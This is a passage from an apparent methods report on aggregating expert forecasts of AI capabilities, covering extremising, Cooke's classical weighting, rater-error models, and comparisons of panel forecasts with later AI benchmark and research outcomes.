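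The improvements are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers fitted each factor to the same questions they used to score it. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the average was on the wrong side of one half, and extremising does the most harm on such questions.

Other studies also found that adjusted averages did better. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) applied a rule with one adjustable parameter to forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 experts, and the rule outperformed several common methods. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner, 2014) reports that adjusting each person's forecasts before averaging their log-odds improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues,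 2021) found that most of the methods it compared beat the simple mean and median, but most were very similar in accuracy. These studies provide evidence against using the plain mean as a forecast, but much less evidence for any particular replacement.

Applying a factor from geopolitical forecasting to a panel of AI experts would be risky, because AI experts see many of the same papers and benchmark results. Their situation may be closer to the case in which everyone saw the same flip, yet a factor of 3.08 would turn the first panel's mean of 0.39 into 0.21. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) notes that teams of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, often need little or no extremising. They know a lot individually and work together, so each member's forecast already reflects much of the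 group's evidence.

Overconfidence can reverse the correction. If events that a panel gives a 95% chance happen only 80% of the time, the right factor is about 0.5, which pulls the average towards one half. Baron and colleagues mention that they later found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because people's judgements had been too extreme.

Pushing an average away from one half can also move it in the wrong direction. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that it should move away from the base rate, the probability that everyone would have started from. For example, it rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days. If several forecasters with separate evidence give a 40% chance of rain tomorrow, they all have evidence for rain, so the combined estimate should be above 40%. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 would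 lower the estimate to 35%.

In the first panel, pushing the log-odds average away from one half lowers it from 0.33 to 0.25. If the experts had started from a base rate of 0.20, pushing the average away from that rate by the same factor would raise it to 0.41. For a list of work tasks, a natural base rate would be the share of such tasks that AI can do, but this is often what the study is trying to find out.

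Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that information shared by all the experts reduces the right amount of extremising and can make it negative. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014), the best amount likewise depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Satopää and colleagues still have a good argument against plain averages, which is that experts often differ in what they know, so it is implausible to treat each one as a noisy instrument measuring one true probability.

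Extremising a list of panel averages by the same factor doesn't change their ranking or which of them are above one half, and it usually makes averages in the middle of the scale less precise. In the running example, 0.62 with a log-odds interval of 0.51 to 0.72 becomes 0.68 with an interval of 0.52 to 0.80. The new interval still leaves out uncertainty about the factor, which researchers can only estimate from earlier questions with known outcomes. Without such questions, they should publish the ordinary average as the main result and the extremised one, at most, as a check on how much the choice of rule changes the result.

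### Weights from test questions

Instead of adjusting the average, researchers can give more weight to better experts. The best-known way of doing so is the "classical method", which the Dutch-based mathematician Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis. It works as follows:

1. Experts answer test questions from their field, often about ten, whose true answers they don't know but the researchers do or soon will. For each quantity, they typically give a central estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
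2. The researchers calculate each expert's statistical accuracy, which is high if about the right share of true values falls inside and outside the ranges.
3. They also calculate informativeness, which is high if the ranges are narrow.
4. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight, and the researchers usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined answers the best score.

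For a panel on AI, a test question could ask what score a new system got on a benchmark before the result comes out.

Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether these weights beat equal ones. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the method's own scoring formula on the same questions that had set the weights. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) instead removed one test question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

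Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that removing one question favours the experts who answered it badly. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert says the chance of heads is 0.8, the other says 0.2, and in a simplified version of the method they deserve equal weight. Leaving out one of the tails makes the first expert seem four times as credible as the second, so the weighted forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32 instead of 0.50. If a head is left out instead, the second expert seems more credible and the missing head gets 0.32.

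Cooke instead split the test questions of 13 studies into halves and used each half to weight the experts' estimates on the other. His weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, and he put the probability of such a result by chance at 0.0012. That overstates the evidence somewhat, because both comparisons in a study involve the same experts. His weights won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two, and won one and lost one in the other two. Excluding the ties, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is about 0.03.

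Later tests mostly favoured the weights. Colson and Cooke found that the weights did better on held-out questions in 26 of 33 newer studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi raised the count to 42 of 49 in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020). The advantage came from narrower ranges. Statistical accuracy was lower than with equal weights, at 0.43 compared with 0.54, although a perfectly accurate forecaster would average only 0.50. The overall score is the method's own, which multiplies accuracy by informativeness, so someone who cares mainly about accurate ranges could reasonably keep equal weights.

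Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts were better than others or just luckier. They randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel and found that the real experts differed much more than the scrambled ones. The probability of this by chance was at most about one in a million. Experts therefore do differ in skill, but measuring the differences well enough to set weights is harder. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten test questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

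Optimising the cut-off may be part of the problem. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts with 20 test questions and scored the forecasts with a standard rule from outside Cooke's method. Compared with equal weights, the weights reduced error on new questions by 13–19% when the cut-off wasn't optimised, but by little or nothing when it was. With the optimised cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts.

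Concentrating the weight on a few experts also makes the average a much less precise estimate of expert opinion. If the weights on a panel of 36 are so unequal that it is equivalent to 1.5 equally weighted experts, the standard error in the running example rises from 0.05 to 0.24. A researcher might accept that loss of precision to get closer to the truth, but couldn't call the result the view of 36 experts.

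Weighting raters is most useful when some of them are clearly unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's approach to panels of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but became fragile when unreliable ones were added. A team that selects its experts carefully therefore has less to gain from weighting them.

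### Models that estimate each rater's errors

Most rating studies have no test questions. Some statistical models try to learn which raters are reliable from the ratings alone. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic version in 1979 for raters who sort items into categories, such as "AI can do this" and "AI can't do this":

1. Take the majority's answer for each item as a first guess at the truth.
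2. Estimate how often each rater gives each answer when the truth is supposedly yes, and when it is supposedly no.
3. Recalculate the probable truth for each item, giving more weight to raters with low estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

A yes from a rater who nearly always says yes adds little information, but a no from that rater is informative. The model can account for this, while a simple vote treats all answers alike. Independent Bayesian classifier combination (IBCC) is similar but starts with a prior distribution for each rater's error rates, so a few ratings from one person don't lead to strong conclusions about that person.

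Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which over 3,000 experts rate countries' political systems, combines ratings using a model for ordered scales. The model assumes that each country has a true position on a continuous scale in each year. Each expert perceives that position with some error, then chooses a category according to personal thresholds. Two experts who perceive the same position may therefore choose different categories, such as "somewhat respected" and "mostly respected". The model estimates each expert's thresholds and the size of their errors, and gives more weight to experts with smaller errors.

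*IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2017) tested six such models on simulated data with the same gaps as the data for a V-Dem question about political killings. When the simulated experts differed in their thresholds and reliability, models that allowed for these differences recovered the true values better than simple averages did. When the experts didn't differ, the models and simple averages did about equally well. These results support the models, but the simulated experts made only the kinds of errors that the models can represent.

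For probability ratings of AI capabilities, a similar model could estimate how high or low each expert tends to rate, and how much error remains after adjusting for that. If the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.12 for one expert and 0.24 for another, the first expert's ratings would get four times the weight. Estimating these errors takes many ratings from each expert. If every expert rates all the items and they are about equally reliable, the weighted mean will be close to the plain mean.

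### The Duckworth study

Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, used IBCC in an early survey of what AI could do. They asked 156 experts in machine learning, robotics and related fields whether existing technology could automate the five most important tasks in each of 70 occupations. The experts gave 4,599 ratings, about 13 per task, from 1 for "not automatable today" to 4 for "completely automatable today". The ratings are now out of date, but the choice of method is still instructive.

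The researchers rejected plain averaging because the four answers are ordered categories. An average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which may not be true. They also argued that IBCC was more likely to recover the correct label because it weights experts by how much their answers agree with the other experts' answers.

The combined labels were more extreme than simple averages, with more of them near 1 and 4. If ten experts rate a task 4 and three rate it 1, the average is 3.3, but a model that estimates the one correct category will probably return 4. It can also assign a high probability to a category that only a small majority chose. Suppose experts choose between two categories and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If eight of 13 (62%) choose one category, it has a 93% chance of being correct.

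Duckworth and colleagues acknowledged that their predictions had larger average errors with these more extreme labels, but considered the labels more representative. They had no direct tests of whether technology could do the tasks, and left that validation to future work, so the study can't show that the labels were closer to the truth than averages would have been. Their objection to averaging is also weaker for probability ratings, since the steps from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.8 are the same size.

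A model trained on the labels predicted scores for 2,067 work activities. Its predictions were within half a point of the experts' combined label 64.5% of the time. Predicting the average score for every activity would have been that close 57.5% of the time.

### How rater models can reward conformity

A model that estimates experts' skill from their agreement with one another can overrate experts who merely agree. Suppose ten experts judge whether AI can do each of 100 tasks, and it can in fact do 70 of them. Seven experts rely on the same outdated benchmark and say yes to only 40 tasks, apart from a few individual mistakes. The other three have tried the newest system and answer every question correctly.

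The model starts from the majority, so it treats the outdated answers as correct. The seven experts in the majority appear to be right about 95% of the time, while the three well-informed experts appear to be right only 70% of the time, because they disagree with the majority on 30 tasks. In a simple version of the model with one accuracy figure per rater, the estimated probability that AI can do one of these disputed tasks is about one in 70 million.

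Plain averaging also gets the disputed tasks wrong, but its score of 0.30 for each is closer than the rater model's and still shows that some experts disagreed. The rater model removes almost all trace of the minority because it assumes that the seven experts' errors were independent, when those errors had a single source.

This is a particular danger in a field that changes as fast as AI, because the first experts to notice a new capability will disagree with everyone else. The best protection is to test AI directly on some of the tasks and give the model the results. Suppose the researchers test 20 tasks, including six of the disputed ones. The three dissenters are right on all 20, and the other seven are right on about 14. If the model estimates the experts' accuracy from these results instead of from their agreement, with a modest allowance for the small number of tests, the probability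 that AI can do each remaining disputed task rises to about 0.98.

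## How panel averages compared with what AI systems did

Testing AI on the tasks a panel assessed can also show how accurate the panel's averages were. The OECD arranged a small test like this in 2023. Forecasts take longer to check, but by late 2026 enough had happened to compare several panels' forecasts with what AI systems did.

### The OECD's check against GPT-3.5

In 2022, the OECD's experts rated AI on 20 PISA science questions. The next year, AI researchers gave 16 of those questions to GPT-3.5, the language model in the first version of ChatGPT, and it solved 12. The model had come out in March 2022, before the experts gave their ratings.

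| Experts' average rating | GPT-3.5 solved it | GPT-3.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 11 | 2 |
| Below 50% | 1 | 2 |

If an average above 50% counts as a yes, the panel was right about 13 questions. Someone who answered yes to every question would have been right about 12. Their answers differ only on the three questions that the panel rated below 50%. The panel was right about two of those, and random guessing would get at least two of the three right half the time.

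Sixteen questions are too few to measure the panel's accuracy precisely. The panel got 13 right, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 57% to 93%. Always answering yes would have scored 75%, near the middle of that range. In the panel's favour, its three mistakes were close calls, with averages of 47%, 55% and 62%. Still, this test can't support the OECD's conclusion that experts "can correctly assess the capabilities" of current AI.

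GPT-3.5 also differed somewhat from the systems the experts had rated. They had been told to imagine developers adapting current techniques to the test, with the budget of a major commercial project, but GPT-3.5 was unmodified. Its successes showed that a question could be solved, but where it failed, a specially adapted system might still have succeeded. The panel's two "no" answers that were counted as correct may therefore have been wrong as well.

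A comparison over time gives clearer evidence of error. The OECD asked experts about the same adult numeracy questions in 2016 and again in 2021–22. According to the majority votes, the share of questions that AI could answer fell by 16 percentage points at medium difficulty (Level 3) and by 35 points among the hardest. AI didn't get worse at mathematics in those years, so at least one set of votes must have been badly wrong. The later panel had split into two camps. On literacy, the estimate rose from 55% to 80%, which fits the arrival of large language models.

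The OECD came to doubt that expert surveys alone could provide robust measures. In 2025 it published capability indicators built on benchmarks and expert review, and in 2026 an occupational measure based on those indicators. This approach still needs experts to choose the benchmarks, interpret the results and judge the tasks that nobody has tested. Using benchmarks avoids experts' mistakes about test scores, but experts can still misjudge what those scores mean for a job.

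### Brier scores and calibration

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome across all questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened (or AI could do the task) and 0 if not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

If an event's real probability is q and a forecaster says p, the score for that question will on average be

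(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only if p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by saying what they believe. The second term comes from chance, which no skill can remove. Even a 60% forecast that matches the true probability has an expected score of 0.24.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes two components of the score, calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They have good resolution if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

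The running example shows how the panel's averages can differ from what AI systems do. Suppose researchers test AI systems on all 50 tasks. The panel's averages, rounded, were 0.3 for 20 tasks and 0.7 for the other 30. The AI systems can do 10 of the first group and 27 of the second, or 74% of the whole list.

| Part of the Brier score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the outcomes | 0.74 × 0.26 | 0.192 |
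| Minus resolution | (20 × 0.24² + 30 × 0.16²) / 50 | −0.038 |
| Plus calibration error | (20 × 0.2² + 30 × 0.2²) / 50 | +0.040 |
| Brier score | | 0.194 |

The panel sorted the tasks fairly well, but its averages were 0.2 too low in both groups. As a result, it scored slightly worse than the 0.192 it would have scored by giving every task a probability of 0.74. Adding 0.2 to all its averages would have improved its score to 0.154 without changing its reliability.

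Crowd forecasts are often well calibrated on other subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A good overall record therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on AI, where Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

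### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The panel run by Murphy and colleagues is the most ambitious attempt to make up for that shortage. It began in June 2025, and the researchers plan to send a survey of five or six questions every month for at least three years. The experts answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. They give a probability for events, and for quantities such as a benchmark score they usually give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the answer.

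Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The researchers score probabilities with the Brier score and ranges with a comparable rule. Some questions resolve within months and others in 2040, so the researchers can eventually check whether the people who do best on the early questions hold different views about the distant ones. The researchers also plan to repeat some questions every year. Writing clear questions is still difficult, and they had to drop one about AI in schools because forecasters interpreted it in opposite ways.

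The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them expected most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, the median expert expected the best AI to score 75% by 2030, and 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. The median member of the public expected 50%.

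### The Riemann hypothesis and a 60% forecast

The outcome is already known for the panel's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems with a prize of $1 million each. The median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one by 2040, while a quarter of the panel gave more than 81% and a quarter gave less than 30%.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted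 proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The question covered substantial assistance, so the answer doesn't depend on how much of the proof was Claude's own work.

The median forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.16. Experts who forecast above 81% have squared errors below 0.04, and those who forecast below 30% have squared errors above 0.49. The proof rules out only a forecast of 0%. This one outcome can't establish that the optimists were right and the median was too low, because an event with a real probability of 60% happens more often than not.

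The outcome, though striking, shifts the odds only modestly toward the group that gave the higher estimate. An event is 2.7 times as likely to happen if its probability is 81% than if it is 30%. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible should now give the higher one a 73% chance of having been the better estimate.

The date of the solution is more informative than the fact that there was one. The experts answered in the late summer of 2025, so a 60% chance of a solution by the end of 2040 corresponds to about 6% per year, if the chance is the same every year. That implies only about a 7% chance of a solution by November 2026. The same calculation gives 13% for an expert who said 81% and 3% for one who said 30%. Anyone who expected AI to improve gradually would have given the first year an even lower chance. So the early date probably surprised nearly everyone on the panel,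 including most of the optimists.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared many more forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd, a writer on AI who also takes part in the expert panel, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

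| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | AI solves a problem of the Millennium kind around 2054 | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Panel experts (median) | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI assists 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
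| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast is the clearest case of a precise average that was wrong. Only 23% of the panel's experts expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030. If about 250 of them answered, the 95% interval for that share is roughly 18% to 28%, so another panel of similar experts would almost certainly also have had a median forecast below 90%. AI scored at least 90% four years early, and because the best score on record can't fall, the forecast will still be wrong in 2030.

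Todd suggests two reasons for the errors, both of which could easily have affected many people at once. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends. Todd also hadn't appreciated that on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecast that assumes the next step will add another two points will be far too low.

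This evidence is limited because Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and doesn't calculate an overall score for each group. Scoring forecasts before their deadline is also lopsided, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in September but can't prove too high until the year is over. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Still, none of this accounts for a gap as large as the one between 32% and 94%.

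An older tournament avoids the problem of early scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions from 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI results that came true:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
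|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters would have a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. That comparison is harsh because it includes only things that happened, and answering 100% to everything would get a perfect score, so the direction of the errors is more informative than their size.

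The same people who underestimated AI were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

### Panel averages against their own members

On a single yes-or-no question, the median can't be more accurate than most of the panel, because everyone on one side of it gave a probability closer to the outcome. Half of the experts therefore beat the median on the Millennium question. The median gains its advantage over many questions, because the experts who beat it change from one question to the next.

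In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast on the resolved questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. If individual accuracy follows a normal curve, that is better than about 84% of the participants. But the median didn't beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur.

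Averaging loses its advantage when the errors all go the same way. If AI keeps progressing faster than the median forecast, the more optimistic half of the panel does better every time, and averaging their forecasts with the rest of the panel's makes the result worse. The median can still be more accurate than most forecasters across the whole tournament, even if the same optimists beat it on every AI question.

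Comparisons of averaging rules show smaller differences. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives Brier scores for forecasts on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. For superforecasters, the median and mean scored almost the same (0.1110 and 0.1123). For the public, the median scored better than the mean (0.1450 and 0.1586). This fits the argument for using the median when some forecasts are far off, which is presumably more common among the public.

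The choice of which forecasters to include in an average can matter more than how their forecasts are combined. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs. A team of the ten best programs trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08. Scores vary so much between questions that the 0.26-point gap was far from statistically significant. Adding forecasters to either team wouldn't solve this, because the number of questions limits the precision of the comparison.

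### Errors beside the stated intervals

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best comparison of forecasters' errors with the ranges they stated beforehand. In the survey it covers, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Some also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

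| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
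| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so the 86% may refer to the older figure. Across all seven questions, 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%.

These ranges are not confidence intervals around the median. For revenue, a 95% confidence interval for the median would probably exclude the true figure of $30.4 billion. It could include that figure only if about 45% of the 317 forecasters had answered at least that much, which is unlikely given a median of $16 billion, especially since many of those who explained their reasoning had assumed that revenue would double or triple from $4.7 billion.

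The forecasters all started from the same outdated figure of $4.7 billion. The survey's organisers had used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the combined figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast assumed that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline may account for 40% of the miss, with the rest due to underestimating growth.

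This panel forecast benchmark scores much more accurately than the others did, which is evidence against the idea that every group always underestimates AI progress. But its median forecast for FrontierMath depended heavily on OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model, which raised the top score from 2% to about 25%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high. The combined median of 40% was nearly perfect because these errors happened to offset each other.

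The survey also asked forecasters for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models in each of three areas, but so few questions can reveal little about the forecasters' accuracy. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised the level in all three areas, giving the medians a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. But if the medians had been the correct probabilities and the events unrelated, there would still have been a 12% chance of all three happening. The events were probably related, because the same company was rating the same models.

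### Why outcomes that share a trend are not independent tests

Checking calibration takes many outcomes. To estimate to within 10 percentage points how often events with a 60% forecast happen, researchers need about 92 such events, even if the events are independent. The outcomes of questions about AI seldom are independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its survey are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability.

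Suppose a panel gives each of 20 benchmark milestones a 50% chance of being reached this year, and AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. In a fast year, AI reaches 80% of such milestones, and in a slow year it reaches 20%. The panel's forecasts are then perfectly calibrated in the long run. In a fast year, though, AI will typically reach about 16 of the 20. An analyst who treats the milestones as independent will calculate that a result this high had less than a 1% chance if the forecasts were right, and will conclude that the panel is far too pessimistic. In a slow year, the same analyst would conclude that the panel is far too optimistic.

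The formula for the effective number of raters also applies to outcomes. In this example, any two outcomes have a correlation of 0.36, so the 20 milestones are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.36), or about 2.6, independent ones. Adding more benchmarks can't raise that above 2.8. With a correlation of 0.3, even the 92 events from the calculation above would be equivalent to about three independent ones.

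Most of the misses that Todd lists therefore have largely the same cause. AI improved faster than expected, so scores in mathematics and programming and the revenue of AI companies also rose faster than expected. A forecaster who gave the faster trend a 50% chance could reasonably have made every one of those errors.

The main evidence for a real shared error is that it recurred. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too little progress, and so did the AI researchers of December 2024 and the expert panel of 2025, though each group had seen more progress than the one before. These periods aren't fully independent, because the same trend ran through all of them, but they are stronger evidence than any number of benchmarks from a single year. They suggest that broad panels have been too slow to expect rapid AI progress to continue, at least for mathematics and benchmark scores.

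Raising all of today's averages to correct for the past error would still be risky. That error was measured over a few years in which progress sped up, so a correction based on it would make the averages too high if progress slowed. Researchers can learn more from the same panel by asking about outcomes that don't all follow one trend, and by comparing its forecasts with a simple extrapolation. They also need to score its forecasts over several years. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030.
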